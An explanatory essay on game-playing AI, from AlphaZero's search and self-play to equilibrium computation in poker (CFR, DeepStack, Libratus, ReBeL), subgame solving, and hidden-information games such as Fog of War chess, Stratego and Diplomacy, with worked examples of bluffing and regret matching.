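# From perfect-information games to the fog of war: what game-playing AI shows about AI strategic advice

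## Perfect and imperfect information, and the games used to study them

Since the late 1940s, researchers have written programs that play games such as chess, Go and poker, partly because a game has fixed rules and a clear result, so anyone can check whether one program plays better than another, or better than a human champion. Programs now beat the strongest humans at chess, Go, two-player poker and the board wargame Stratego. Wars and negotiations also consist of moves and counter-moves, so these results bear on how far a commander or a diplomat can rely on a program that recommends actions but leaves the decision to them.

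The games differ in what the players can see. Two chess players see the same board and know every move that led to it. Game theorists, who study decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, call this perfect information. Poker is a game of imperfect information. Each player holds cards that the opponent cannot see, and bets partly to mislead. A military commander is in a similar position. In *On War*, his early nineteenth-century treatise, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz wrote that "Each Commander can only fully know his own position". News of the enemy comes in reports, which may be wrong. Clausewitz thought war was "the most like a gambling game" of all human activities.

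The "fog of war" is this uncertainty about the enemy's forces, and often about one's own. The image comes from Clausewitz, who wrote that three-quarters of the things on which action in war rests lie in a fog (*Nebel*; "clouds" in an older English translation) of uncertainty. Geographical Imaginations' *The fog-horn of war* points out that he never used the phrase itself. Phrase Finder's *The fog of war* gives the common attribution to a British colonel, Lonsdale Hale, in 1896.

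### The recipe that mastered chess and Go

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the classic design of a chess program to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. One part of the program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and another scores each position reached. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same design. Programs took longer to beat top players at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, roughly a decade earlier than specialists had expected.

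*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) describes AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which started from the rules and random play and used no human expertise. Its method has three parts, and most later programs either borrow all three or replace one.

The first part is a value for each position. A neural network takes in the board and outputs a probability for every possible move and a number v that estimates the game's result (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss).

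During play, AlphaZero uses search to choose its moves, simulating many possible continuations from the current position. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as likely, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has seldom tried. It then chooses the move it visited most often in these simulations. Because the network steers the search towards promising lines, AlphaZero needed to examine only about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the strongest conventional program of the time.

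Self-play, or learning by playing many games against copies of oneself, supplies the training. AlphaZero chooses the moves for both sides by search and records the result z at the end. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small term that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. The first term is large when the predicted result v was far from the actual one. The second is large when the network's move probabilities p differ from π, the probabilities at which the search arrived. A better network makes for a better search, and the better search then gives the network better examples to copy.

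AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, with some 5,000 specialised processors used only to generate games. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Chess programs have since improved, but researchers still start from AlphaZero's combination of a learned value function, search and self-play.

Combining search with self-play relies on two assumptions that hold in chess and Go. The first is that each position has a single correct value, regardless of who reached it or how. This fails when players hide information from each other, because the value of a move can then depend on how often the player would have made it. The second is that a copy of oneself is a good enough training opponent, which loses its mathematical justification in games with more than two players.

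### The vocabulary

In a game of *imperfect information*, at least one player knows something relevant that another does not. In poker, for example, each player holds cards that the others can't see. Rock-paper-scissors also has imperfect information, because the players choose simultaneously and neither knows what the other will show.

An *information set* is all the positions that a player cannot tell apart, given what that player has seen. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two people roll two dice each, showing one and hiding the other. If your opponent shows a 4, your information set contains six positions, one for each possible value of the hidden die, and you have to choose one course of action for all six.

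A *mixed strategy* is a plan for choosing among actions at random with set probabilities, such as showing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. In theory, a chess player loses nothing by always making the same best move in a given position, but when information is hidden, opponents can exploit a fixed habit. If a poker player bets heavily only with strong cards, for example, opponents will soon learn to fold.

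In a *two-player zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains the other loses, as in two-player poker, where every dollar one player wins comes from the other. In a *general-sum game*, gains and losses need not cancel, so both sides can come out ahead or both can suffer, as when two firms ruin each other in a price war. Clausewitz recognized the distinction, though he didn't use these terms. He observed that in a battle, the victory of one side destroys that of the other. But he also imagined a state that conquers a single province and wants nothing more, facing an enemy who would rather accept the loss than fight on. Those two make peace, which they could not do if every gain for one were an equal loss for the other.

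A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Brown and colleagues use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stake doubles from one point to two whenever either player shows scissors. In equilibrium, both players show rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. Against this strategy, rock loses one point to paper 40 per cent of the time and wins two points from scissors 20 per cent of the time, for an average of zero. Paper and scissors also average zero, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

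*Exploitability* measures how much more than the equilibrium value a best-responding opponent could win against a strategy. Suppose a player of this modified game still plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. An opponent who always shows rock loses one point a third of the time and wins two points a third of the time. The opponent therefore gains an average of a third of a point per round, which is the strategy's exploitability. The 40–40–20 strategy has an exploitability of zero.

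In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. But the strategy does not adapt to exploit a weak opponent's mistakes. Against someone who shows rock every time, the 40–40–20 player only breaks even, whereas a player who noticed the habit and always answered with paper would win a point a round.

Measuring exploitability exactly requires computing the best possible reply to a strategy, which is infeasible in a game as large as Stratego, as Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. For the larger games, the evidence therefore consists mostly of results against strong humans and other programs. These results are good evidence of strength, but they cannot rule out a weakness that nobody has yet found.

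### The test games

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is a form of poker for two players. In the version researchers use, each player starts a hand with $20,000, and one must bet $50 and the other $100 (the "blinds"). Each then receives two private cards, for which there are only 1,326 possible combinations. Four rounds of betting follow. The dealer turns up three shared cards after the first round and one more after each of the next two. At each turn a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise by any amount up to the whole stack, which is what "no-limit" means. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins. Researchers report winnings in thousandths of the larger blind per hand (mbb/hand), so 50 mbb/hand is $5 a hand at these stakes.

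In Fog of War chess, each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can legally move to. A player whose pawn is blocked knows that something stands in front of it, but not what. There is no check or checkmate. A player wins by capturing the opponent's king, and one who fails to notice an attack on their own king loses it. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) stress in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that a player's information set can grow from hundreds of positions to millions and shrink back to hundreds within a few moves. A related game, Kriegspiel, is the oldest chess variant with hidden pieces. It dates from 1899, and its inventor based it on a war game that the Prussian army used for training in Clausewitz's day.

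Stratego gives each player 40 pieces of different ranks on a ten-by-ten board. Before play begins, both players secretly arrange their pieces on the four rows nearest them, so each can see where the opponent's pieces stand but not what they are. The players take turns to move one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal their ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board, or both do if they are equal. One exception is the Spy, which captures the highest-ranking piece if it attacks first. A player wins by capturing the enemy's flag or, under the rules in the language-model benchmark *DSGBench* (2025), by trapping all of the opponent's movable pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements above 10³³, compared with 1,326 possible hands in poker. A game can last hundreds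 of moves, so a player may have to keep a secret or maintain a bluff for a long time.

Diplomacy has seven players, each commanding one of the European powers before the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls at least 18 wins outright. On each turn everyone writes orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its ground, move, carry an army across water or support another unit. Units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended place needs support. That support can come from another power's unit, which makes allies close to indispensable. In the full game, called full-press, players talk privately between turns. They can promise anything, and no rule obliges them to keep a promise. No-press Diplomacy removes the messages, so players can signal their intentions only through their orders.

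Many games of Diplomacy end without an outright winner. For these, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) scores each player by the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. A player with 17 centres, facing rivals with 10 and 7, gets about 66 per cent of the total.

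### Three added difficulties, and what counts as transfer

Poker, Fog of War chess and Stratego each add hidden information to the chess player's situation and change little else. Each game still has two players with exactly opposed interests, so an equilibrium strategy offers the same guarantee as in chess, and the difficulty is finding one. The three games differ mainly in how much the players hide and for how long.

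No-press Diplomacy brings the number of players to seven. Its scores always add up to the same total, so the seven can't all gain, but any two can gain at the expense of the rest. A player who treats everyone as an enemy will do badly against players who cooperate. A good move therefore depends on what the others expect of an ally, and those expectations come from custom as much as from calculation.

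Full-press Diplomacy adds negotiation, in which players may lie. Talk is useless in a two-player zero-sum game, because you do better to ignore anything your opponent wants you to believe. It starts to matter when players' interests partly overlap. A proposal may then be sincere, or sincere when made but broken later, and the listener has to judge which. A real conflict usually combines all three difficulties with others that no board game includes.

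A technique can be said to *transfer* from one of these games to another if it works there unchanged or after modification. AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's method from Go to chess, needed fairly mild modifications. AlphaGo Zero had multiplied its training data by rotating and reflecting the board, which is harmless in Go but wrong in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. Silver and colleagues dropped this step. Among other changes, they had the network estimate the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess, unlike Go, allows draws. They kept the combination of a learned value, search and self-play. Hidden information requires much deeper changes. A program may keep winning even when the proof that justified its method no longer applies, so its record of wins and its theoretical guarantees have to be assessed separately.

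## Computing a strategy that cannot be exploited: poker

A large bet with a worthless poker hand can be excellent if the player seldom makes it, and ruinous if the player always does. Bowling, Burch and colleagues recall in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that Émile Borel and John von Neumann, two founders of game theory, looked for a mathematical reason to bluff. A single bet is enough to show such a reason.

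### Why a poker player has to bluff

In a simple example, a poker hand has reached its last bet with $100 in the pot. The bettor holds an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise. The opponent holds a middling hand that beats only the worthless one. The bettor can bet $100 or show the cards without betting, and the opponent can match the bet or fold.

A bettor who never bluffs earns $50 a hand on average, because the caller learns to fold to every bet and the bettor collects the $100 pot with the unbeatable hand and nothing with the worthless one. A bettor who bets every time also averages $50, because the caller then calls every time and the bettor wins $200 on half the hands and loses $100 on the other half.

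The bettor can do better by bluffing some of the time. To find the right proportion, *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives the principle that players mix their actions in equilibrium when the alternatives are equally good for them. Each player's probabilities must therefore leave the other player indifferent between the actions they mix.

Let b be the share of bets that are bluffs. Calling wins $200 against a bluff (the pot plus the bet) and loses $100 against the unbeatable hand. Folding wins and loses nothing. The caller is indifferent when

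200b − 100(1 − b) = 0, which gives b = 1/3.

One bet in three should be a bluff. Since the bettor always bets the unbeatable hand, this means bluffing with half of the worthless hands.

Now let c be the probability that the caller calls. A bluff wins the $100 pot if the caller folds and loses $100 if the caller calls, while giving up with the worthless hand earns nothing. The bettor is indifferent when

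100(1 − c) − 100c = 0, which gives c = 1/2.

With these proportions the bettor averages $75 a hand, and the caller can do nothing to reduce it. If the caller always folds, the bettor collects $100 on three-quarters of the hands, which averages $75. If the caller always calls, the bettor wins $200 on half the hands and loses $100 on a quarter of them, which also averages $75.

Both proportions depend on the size of the bet. For a pot P and a bet B, the same two equations give b = B/(P + 2B) for the share of bets that are bluffs and c = P/(P + B) for how often the opponent calls. A bet of half the pot should be a bluff one time in four, and the opponent should call it two times in three.

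### Learning from regret

Two equations settle the bluffing example, and the modified rock-paper-scissors of the previous section, where scissors doubles the stake, is nearly as easy. Suppose the opponent shows rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. The average scores of the three moves are then

- rock: 2s − p
- paper: r − 2s
- scissors: 2p − 2r

The rules are the same for both players, so neither can expect a profit in equilibrium, and all three scores must equal zero. The first line gives p = 2s and the second gives r = 2s. The probabilities add up to one, so 5s = 1, and the equilibrium is 40 per cent rock, 40 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors.

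Nobody can solve the equations for a full game of poker this way. Most poker solvers (programs that compute an approximate equilibrium) instead approach the answer through repeated play, and many of them build on a rule called regret matching, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. After each round, the player works out what every move would have scored against the opponent's move. The regret for a move is that score minus the score the player got. The player keeps a running total of each move's regret, and in the next round chooses each move that has a positive total with probability proportional to its total. If no total is positive, the player chooses among all the moves with equal probability.

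Here are three rounds of the doubled-scissors game, starting from equal chances.

| Round | Player shows | Opponent shows | Score | Total regret: rock, paper, scissors | Chances next round: rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | −1 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1/4, 3/4 |
| 2 | scissors | rock | −2 | 2, 4, 3 | 2/9, 4/9, 3/9 |
| 3 | paper | rock | +1 | 1, 4, 0 | 1/5, 4/5, 0 |

In the first round the player loses a point. Paper would have tied, which is one point better, and scissors would have won two points, which is three better. The player therefore strongly favours scissors in round 2, plays it, and loses to rock. In round 3 the player wins with paper, so the other two moves would have done worse and their totals fall.

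The player's probabilities change from round to round and show no sign of settling. But if both players follow the rule, the *average* of their probabilities over all the rounds approaches the equilibrium. Neller and Lanctot note that this holds for every two-player zero-sum game.

### From one decision to a whole game

A hand of poker strings many decisions together, and the value of a bet now depends on what both players will do later. In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, extended the idea to such games with a method called counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). The program plays against itself and keeps a separate record of regrets for every information set, that is, for every situation as the player sees it. The regret for an action a in the information set I, after T rounds, is

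R(I, a) = (1/T) × Σₜ qₜ(I) × [uₜ(I, a) − uₜ(I)]

where the sum runs over all rounds t. Here uₜ(I) is what the player could expect to win from I onwards with the strategies of round t, and uₜ(I, a) is the same figure if the player always chose a at that point. The weight qₜ(I) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to I if the player did everything possible to get there. This "if" is what makes the regret counterfactual. A situation that the opponent hardly ever allows to arise counts for little.

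In the next round, the program applies regret matching separately in each information set. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game never exceeds the sum of the positive regrets in the individual information sets, so limiting regret in each set also limits it for the whole game. They also proved that this regret is at most a constant divided by √T, where T is the number of rounds, so playing four times as many rounds halves the limit on the error.

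As both players' regrets approach zero, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the first player has won u per hand on average, so the second has won −u, and neither has a regret above ε. Then no fixed strategy could have earned the first player more than u + ε against the second player's average strategy, and none could have earned the second player more than −u + ε against the first player's. The first player's average strategy therefore earns at least u − ε against any strategy. When the two average strategies play each other, the first player gets at least u − ε and could get at most u + ε by switching, a gain of at most 2ε. The same limit applies to the second player.

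A player using an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, even against an opponent who knows the strategy in full. This guarantee requires a balanced game, but a single hand of poker favours one seat because of the order of betting. Players therefore take turns as dealer, and the guarantee applies to the average over both seats.

### What the solvers achieved

A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand), because they give up the large forced bet on half the hands and the small one on the other half. Professionals consider 50 mbb/hand a sizable margin.

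The first full-size target was heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of Texas hold'em in which the rules fix the size of every bet and cap the number of raises. It has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Bowling and colleagues solved it in 2015, although in 1997 Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer had thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve poker games of this kind. They used CFR+, a variant of CFR that never lets an action's total regret fall below zero, so an action that has looked bad for a long time can return to use as soon as it proves useful. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers, or about 900 years of work for a single processor core.

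The resulting strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/hand. To decide whether that was close enough to zero, Bowling and colleagues imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and always makes the best possible reply. Even after those 61 million hands, luck would make it impossible to distinguish an edge of 1 mbb/hand from no edge with 95 per cent confidence. They therefore call the game "essentially" solved. The solution also settles some old arguments among players, confirming that the dealer has an advantage, worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/hand, and should almost never open by just calling. However, it folds fewer hands than most human players do when it is not the dealer.

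No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for any computer to pass through even once. For years, researchers instead solved a smaller game that resembled it. For example, a program may treat a bet of $101 as a bet of $100, and a king-high flush as a queen-high one (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). The guarantee that the strategy cannot be exploited then covers only the smaller game. Zinkevich and colleagues warned of this in 2007. Their strategy for a simplified limit hold'em was almost unexploitable in that simplified game, but this did not show that it was safe in the full game.

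Strong poker programs can still be easy to exploit if their strategies approximate an equilibrium of a simplified game instead of the full one. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of programs that had entered the annual computer poker competition, including leading entrants from 2016. The test gave an opponent full knowledge of each program's strategy and let it choose replies by a fairly simple calculation. This opponent won more than 3,000 mbb/hand from every program built on a simplified game, so those programs would have lost less by folding every hand. These figures are lower bounds, since a cleverer opponent might win more.

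Two programs overcame this problem at almost the same time by recomputing the strategy during play for the situation they had reached (subgame solving, explained in the next section). DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two Prague universities, played 33 professionals from 17 countries in late 2016. It won 492 mbb/hand over 44,852 hands, more than four standard deviations above zero. Moravčík and colleagues then used a statistical method that removes much of the luck of the cards and estimated the win rate at 486 mbb/hand, more than 20 standard deviations above zero.

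That margin probably overstates the program's strength somewhat. The organisers asked each professional for 3,000 hands, but only 11 of the 33 finished. DeepStack beat those 11 by an estimated 394 mbb/hand, and its margin was statistically significant against ten of them. Brown and Sandholm also point out that the professionals were not specialists in the two-player game. The test that had won thousands from the older programs won nothing from DeepStack, which is perhaps better evidence, though it can't rule out a weakness that only a more elaborate opponent would find. Moravčík and colleagues proved a limit on how exploitable their method is, but the proof does not cover the program's shortcut of considering only a handful of bet sizes at each step to play at human speed.

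Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, faced stronger opposition. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four of the best specialists in the two-player game, who split a $200,000 prize pool according to their results. It won by 147 mbb/hand, or about $1.76 million in chips at stakes of $50 and $100. Brown and colleagues give the uncertainty as 39 mbb/hand (one standard deviation). If one treats the hands as independent, luck would produce such a result roughly twice in 10,000 tries. Libratus finished ahead of each of the four players, but its lead over the best of them, Dong Kim, was only 29 mbb/hand with an uncertainty of 78, too small to show which of the two was better.

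Libratus looked at the bet sizes its professional opponents used most often, picked those that its precomputed strategy handled worst, and computed a proper reply to about three of them each night. The professionals' search for weaknesses showed where the program needed to improve. Libratus was not trying to exploit their mistakes, and the repairs held against any opponent.

### Whether plain self-play would have been enough

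AlphaZero's self-play doesn't need regrets or information sets, but the same method runs into trouble in games with hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner that always switches to the best reply to its latest move goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and at every stage an opponent who knows its current move can beat it. Learners that shift their probabilities gradually change more smoothly, but they generally also circle, drift away or behave chaotically. CFR avoids this by using the average of its strategies over all rounds.

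For about a decade, researchers training neural networks on such games therefore adapted methods with theoretical guarantees. Some trained each new version against the average of all earlier ones, some against an equilibrium mixture of them, and some built on CFR. All of these methods need a lot of computation or are hard to combine with neural networks. Training against earlier versions, for instance, requires solving a complete learning problem at every step.

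Regularisation is a cheaper cure. It adds a penalty that keeps the strategy from running to extremes. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, describe one such method, magnetic mirror descent, in which each update chooses the strategy π that maximises

(expected score) − α × D(π, ρ) − (1/η) × D(π, current strategy).

D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and ρ is a fixed reference, such as equal chances for every move. The first penalty pulls the learner towards ρ like a magnet. This pull grows as the learner moves towards all-rock or all-paper in response to the latest best reply, so the circling gradually fades. The second penalty keeps each step small. The pull towards ρ also introduces some bias. In the doubled-scissors game, setting ρ to one-third for each move would leave the learner somewhat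 away from 40–40–20, and the error disappears only as α, the strength of the pull, shrinks to zero.

Rudolph and colleagues noticed that ordinary policy-gradient methods contain similar ingredients. These general-purpose learning algorithms make moves more likely if they led to good results, and they usually include a bonus for staying random and a limit on the size of each step. Researchers had mostly treated them as weak baselines. To test whether they were, the team wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games with millions of information sets: a version of Liar's Dice, and four variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They then compared three generic methods with four specialised ones, including the algorithm behind the Stratego program of Perolat and colleagues.

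The researchers first tried 50 settings for each combination of method and game, with three runs per setting. They then ran the five best settings for each combination ten more times from fresh starts, for a total of about 7,000 runs. The specialised methods did not outperform the generic ones, and most did clearly worse, both in exploitability and in direct matches. In MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026), co-author Samuel Sokota says this had gone unnoticed partly because it was hard to tell which methods worked without the engineering needed for rigorous evaluation.

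The generic methods used a stronger push towards randomness than is usual in problems with a single learner, so the result does not vindicate plain self-play. Earlier studies may have missed this setting. Rudolph and colleagues also caution that four of their five games resemble each other, that they tested only one version of each family of specialised methods, and that all runs stopped after ten million steps. Because they had expected the specialised methods to lose and had tuned those methods themselves, they published every run.

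Fan and Farina's 2026 follow-up, *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, identified another problem. An equilibrium player keeps choosing at random even after training is complete, so the result of a game depends as much on the random choices made after a move as on the move itself. The paper's method removes much of this noise by estimating the value of every possible later action and averaging over them, whereas the standard method uses only the action the player happened to take. In three of the games from the 2025 study, this lowered exploitability by more than 15 per cent compared with tuned generic methods and used about 5 per cent more computation.

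Fan and Farina also trained a program for no-limit hold'em in 63 hours on four graphics cards. With no search during play, it beat Slumbot, a strong poker program, by 33 ± 19 mbb/hand over a million hands, though they do not consider the result decisive. Beating Slumbot is also weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit, because the 2016 version of Slumbot was among the programs that lost more than 3,000 mbb/hand to a well-informed opponent. Self-play with regularisation can now do much of what CFR does in poker, but at full size it has neither a general proof of convergence nor a match result like that of Libratus.

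### Safe, but not greedy

The bluffing example can show how much an equilibrium player gives up against a weak opponent. Suppose the opponent calls only 30 per cent of bets instead of the equilibrium 50 per cent. Each bluff then earns $40 on average ($100 seven times in ten, minus $100 three times in ten). The equilibrium bettor still bluffs with half of the worthless hands and makes $75 a hand, the same as against any other caller. A bettor who noticed this and bluffed with every worthless hand would make $85 a hand. But if the caller noticed in turn and began to call every bet, that bettor would make only $50.

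Brown and Sandholm said they left exploitation out of Libratus because of this risk. A few cautious techniques take advantage of an opponent's mistakes without opening the player to attack. In 2013, Neller and Lanctot described a related question as open: how a program can find the equilibrium that profits most from an opponent's errors when a game has several.

An equilibrium player can still win a lot at poker. In rock-paper-scissors it can only break even, but in poker many actions lose money against it. For example, a player who calls a $100 bet with a hand too weak to beat even a bluff loses the $100 every time. The equilibrium player profits from such mistakes without having to notice them, and even the best humans made enough of them to lose 147 mbb/hand to Libratus.

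The guarantee against losing holds only on average, over many hands. Bowling and colleagues put the standard deviation of a single hand of limit hold'em at about five big blinds. Over 1,000 hands, luck alone typically moves a player's average by some 158 mbb/hand, three times the margin that professionals consider sizable. A player with a perfect strategy can easily lose a session of that length to a worse player.

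## Looking ahead when positions are hidden

A chess program chooses a move by scoring the positions that each move leads to. In a game with hidden information, this procedure can fail to find a good move even if every score is correct.

### Why chess-style search fails

Brown and colleagues demonstrate the failure with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which rounds involving scissors count double. One player chooses first and the other then chooses without seeing that move, which is equivalent to choosing at the same time. The first player searches one step ahead and gives each of the three resulting positions its equilibrium value, which is zero in every case. The search therefore rates "always rock" as highly as the equilibrium strategy of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, although an opponent who expected rock would win a point every round.

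A chess position has the same value however often a player aims for it, but when information is hidden, the value of an action can depend on how often the player chooses it. In the previous section's poker example, if the bettor bluffs with fewer than half of the worthless hands, the opponent does best to fold every time, so each bluff wins $100. If the bettor bluffs with more than half, the opponent does best to call every time, and each bluff loses $100. A search therefore can't assign a single value to bluffing.

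Fog of War chess has the same problem. In one common opening trap, White's queen can move to the edge of the board and attack the black king along a diagonal, where Black cannot see it. If White always did this, it would achieve little, because Black would always block the diagonal. Zhang and Sandholm calculate that White can instead win almost a full pawn on average by making the queen move rarely and usually bringing out a knight to threaten a pawn, because Black has no reply that meets both threats. If a player never varies, an opponent who has learned the pattern can work out that player's hidden moves while keeping their own hidden.

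### Turning hidden cards into a visible position

Researchers made looking ahead work in poker by changing what counts as a position. Brown and colleagues explain the change with a card game in which two players each receive one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On your turn, you announce how likely you would be to fold, call or raise with each of the 52 cards you might hold. The referee looks at your card, picks an action at random using the probabilities you announced for that card, and carries out the action.

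Everyone hears the announcement and sees the action, so everyone can work out how likely each card now is. Suppose the bettor in the poker example announces "always bet the unbeatable hand, and bet the worthless one half the time". The referee then bets on three-quarters of all hands, and one-quarter of all hands are bluffs. After a bet, the probability of a bluff is therefore 1/4 divided by 3/4, or one-third. Both players reach this figure, since the bettor has not seen the hand either.

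The two versions are strategically identical as long as the players of the original game know each other's strategies. Game theorists often assume they do, because an adversary would work out a strategy over many games. But in the referee's version, the players have no secrets from each other. Each position consists of the public actions so far and 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold. Such a position is called a *public belief state*. It contains the probabilities that an outside observer who knows all players' strategies would give to each player's possible private information.

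In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single value, and this makes looking ahead meaningful again. In the doubled-scissors game, a first player who shows rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s creates a public belief state with the value

−max(2s − p, r − 2s, 2p − 2r),

which is what remains after the opponent's best reply. The value is 0 for the 40–40–20 mix, −1/3 for equal chances and −1 for "always rock". A player who looks one step ahead over plans, instead of over single moves, can now see which plan is best.

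The drawback is that a move in the card game becomes a list of 156 probabilities, three for each card, and no program can try every such list. The team's program ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning, built at Facebook in 2020) therefore looks a few moves ahead in the ordinary game and uses counterfactual regret minimisation to compute an approximate equilibrium for those moves. A neural network takes in the public belief state at the end of those moves and estimates what each possible hand is worth there. The computation changes the players' strategies, which changes these beliefs, so the network has to estimate the values again in every round of the computation.

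ReBeL trains this network through self-play. After each search, it adds the values it computed to the training data, moves to one of the belief states where the search stopped looking ahead, and repeats the process until the hand is over. If nothing is hidden, a public belief state is just a position on the board, and the method becomes something close to AlphaZero with a different kind of search. Brown and colleagues proved that ReBeL converges to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game.

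DeepStack, the earlier poker program, learned its values from randomly generated belief states instead of self-play. Brown and colleagues compare this to studying Go by placing stones at random. They tested both approaches in a simplified form of hold'em that skips the betting decisions in the first two rounds. The network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful, while the one trained through self-play was about as exploitable as a strategy computed with 125 iterations of regret minimisation on the whole game. Leading poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations.

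In full no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, the professional who had done best against Libratus, by 165 ± 69 mbb/hand (one standard deviation) over 7,500 hands. It never took more than five seconds for a decision and used far less poker knowledge than its predecessors, although its developers still gave it a short list of typical bet sizes.

### Recomputing in the middle of a game

A program doesn't know a real opponent's strategy, so it can't know the true public belief state. This complicates subgame solving, in which a program recomputes its strategy in finer detail for the part of the game it has reached. The simplest approach is to assume that the opponent has followed the equilibrium computed earlier. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, a 2026 paper, uses the usual name for this approach, unsafe subgame solving.

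In the poker example, the caller faces a bet and assumes that one bet in three is a bluff. Calling and folding then look equally good, so the computation could settle on "always fold". A bettor who foresaw this would bet every hand and win $100 each time, instead of averaging $75 under equilibrium play. "Always call" would cost the caller just as much, because the bettor would stop bluffing and win $200 with the unbeatable hand, which comes up half the time, again averaging $100.

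Safe subgame solving prevents this by limiting each hand the opponent might hold to what it could expect to earn under the strategy computed earlier. In the example, that strategy was to call half the time. Betting against it with a worthless hand earns nothing on average, the same as giving up, and betting with an unbeatable hand earns $150. If the caller now calls with probability c, the worthless hand earns 100 − 200c, which is within its limit only if c is at least 1/2. The unbeatable hand earns 100 + 100c, which is within its limit only if c is at most 1/2, so the recomputed strategy must also call half the time.

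The limits matter even for hands the opponent turns out not to hold. If the caller's new strategy let the bettor win too much with worthless hands, a bettor who anticipated it would reach this point with more of them.

Programs usually impose the limits by adding an artificial choice at the start of the subgame. Researchers call this choice a gadget, as does *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026). The opponent sees their hand and can either accept the limit as their payoff or play on. If the new strategy gives some hand more than its limit, the opponent plays on with that hand, and the solver has to correct the strategy. In another version, the opponent chooses which hand to hold, and the solver maximizes its smallest improvement over the limits. Zhang and Sandholm add a refinement from the poker programs. If the opponent lost value through a mistake on the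 way to the subgame, the solver can relax the limit by that amount without becoming easier to exploit.

According to Brown and colleagues, these extra constraints weakened play in practice, so no competitive program had adopted them in full. ReBeL avoids them by stopping its computation at a randomly chosen round and treating both players' strategies in that round as the true ones. A single run may produce a lopsided strategy, such as "always rock" in the doubled-scissors game, but this does no harm if it happens 40 per cent of the time and the opponent can't predict when.

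*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) offers another way around the difficulty. In cooperative games, where all players share one score, having everyone announce their plans removes the hidden information without side effects. In a two-player zero-sum game, the version with announced plans has solutions that fail in the original. A player who hears "40–40–20" can answer with paper every time and lose nothing, but anyone who always plays paper in the original game is easy to beat. The paper shows that certain regularised equilibria avoid this problem and can come as close to a Nash equilibrium as one likes. Regularisation penalises straying from a reference strategy, which rules out such arbitrary replies. It later became central to the strongest Stratego program.

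### Where the poker method stops

All of these poker methods rely on common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. In two-player hold'em, the only secrets are each player's two cards. Once the shared cards are on the table, both players can list the remaining possibilities. There are never more than about 1.6 million (1,326 possible hands for one player times 1,225 for the other), so a computer can hold the whole list in memory.

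In Fog of War chess, the players' common knowledge is much harder to work out. Zhang and Sandholm give two seemingly unrelated positions, each reached after two moves by both sides. In one, White has brought out both knights. In the other, Black's queen has crossed the board. In the first position, White cannot rule out a slightly different one, in which Black could not rule out yet another, and nine such links lead to the second position. If the first position is the true one, both players know that the second is not, both know that both know it, and so on for eight levels. This fails at the ninth level, so it never becomes common knowledge that the second position can be ruled out, and a method that needs the whole common-knowledge set has to include both positions.

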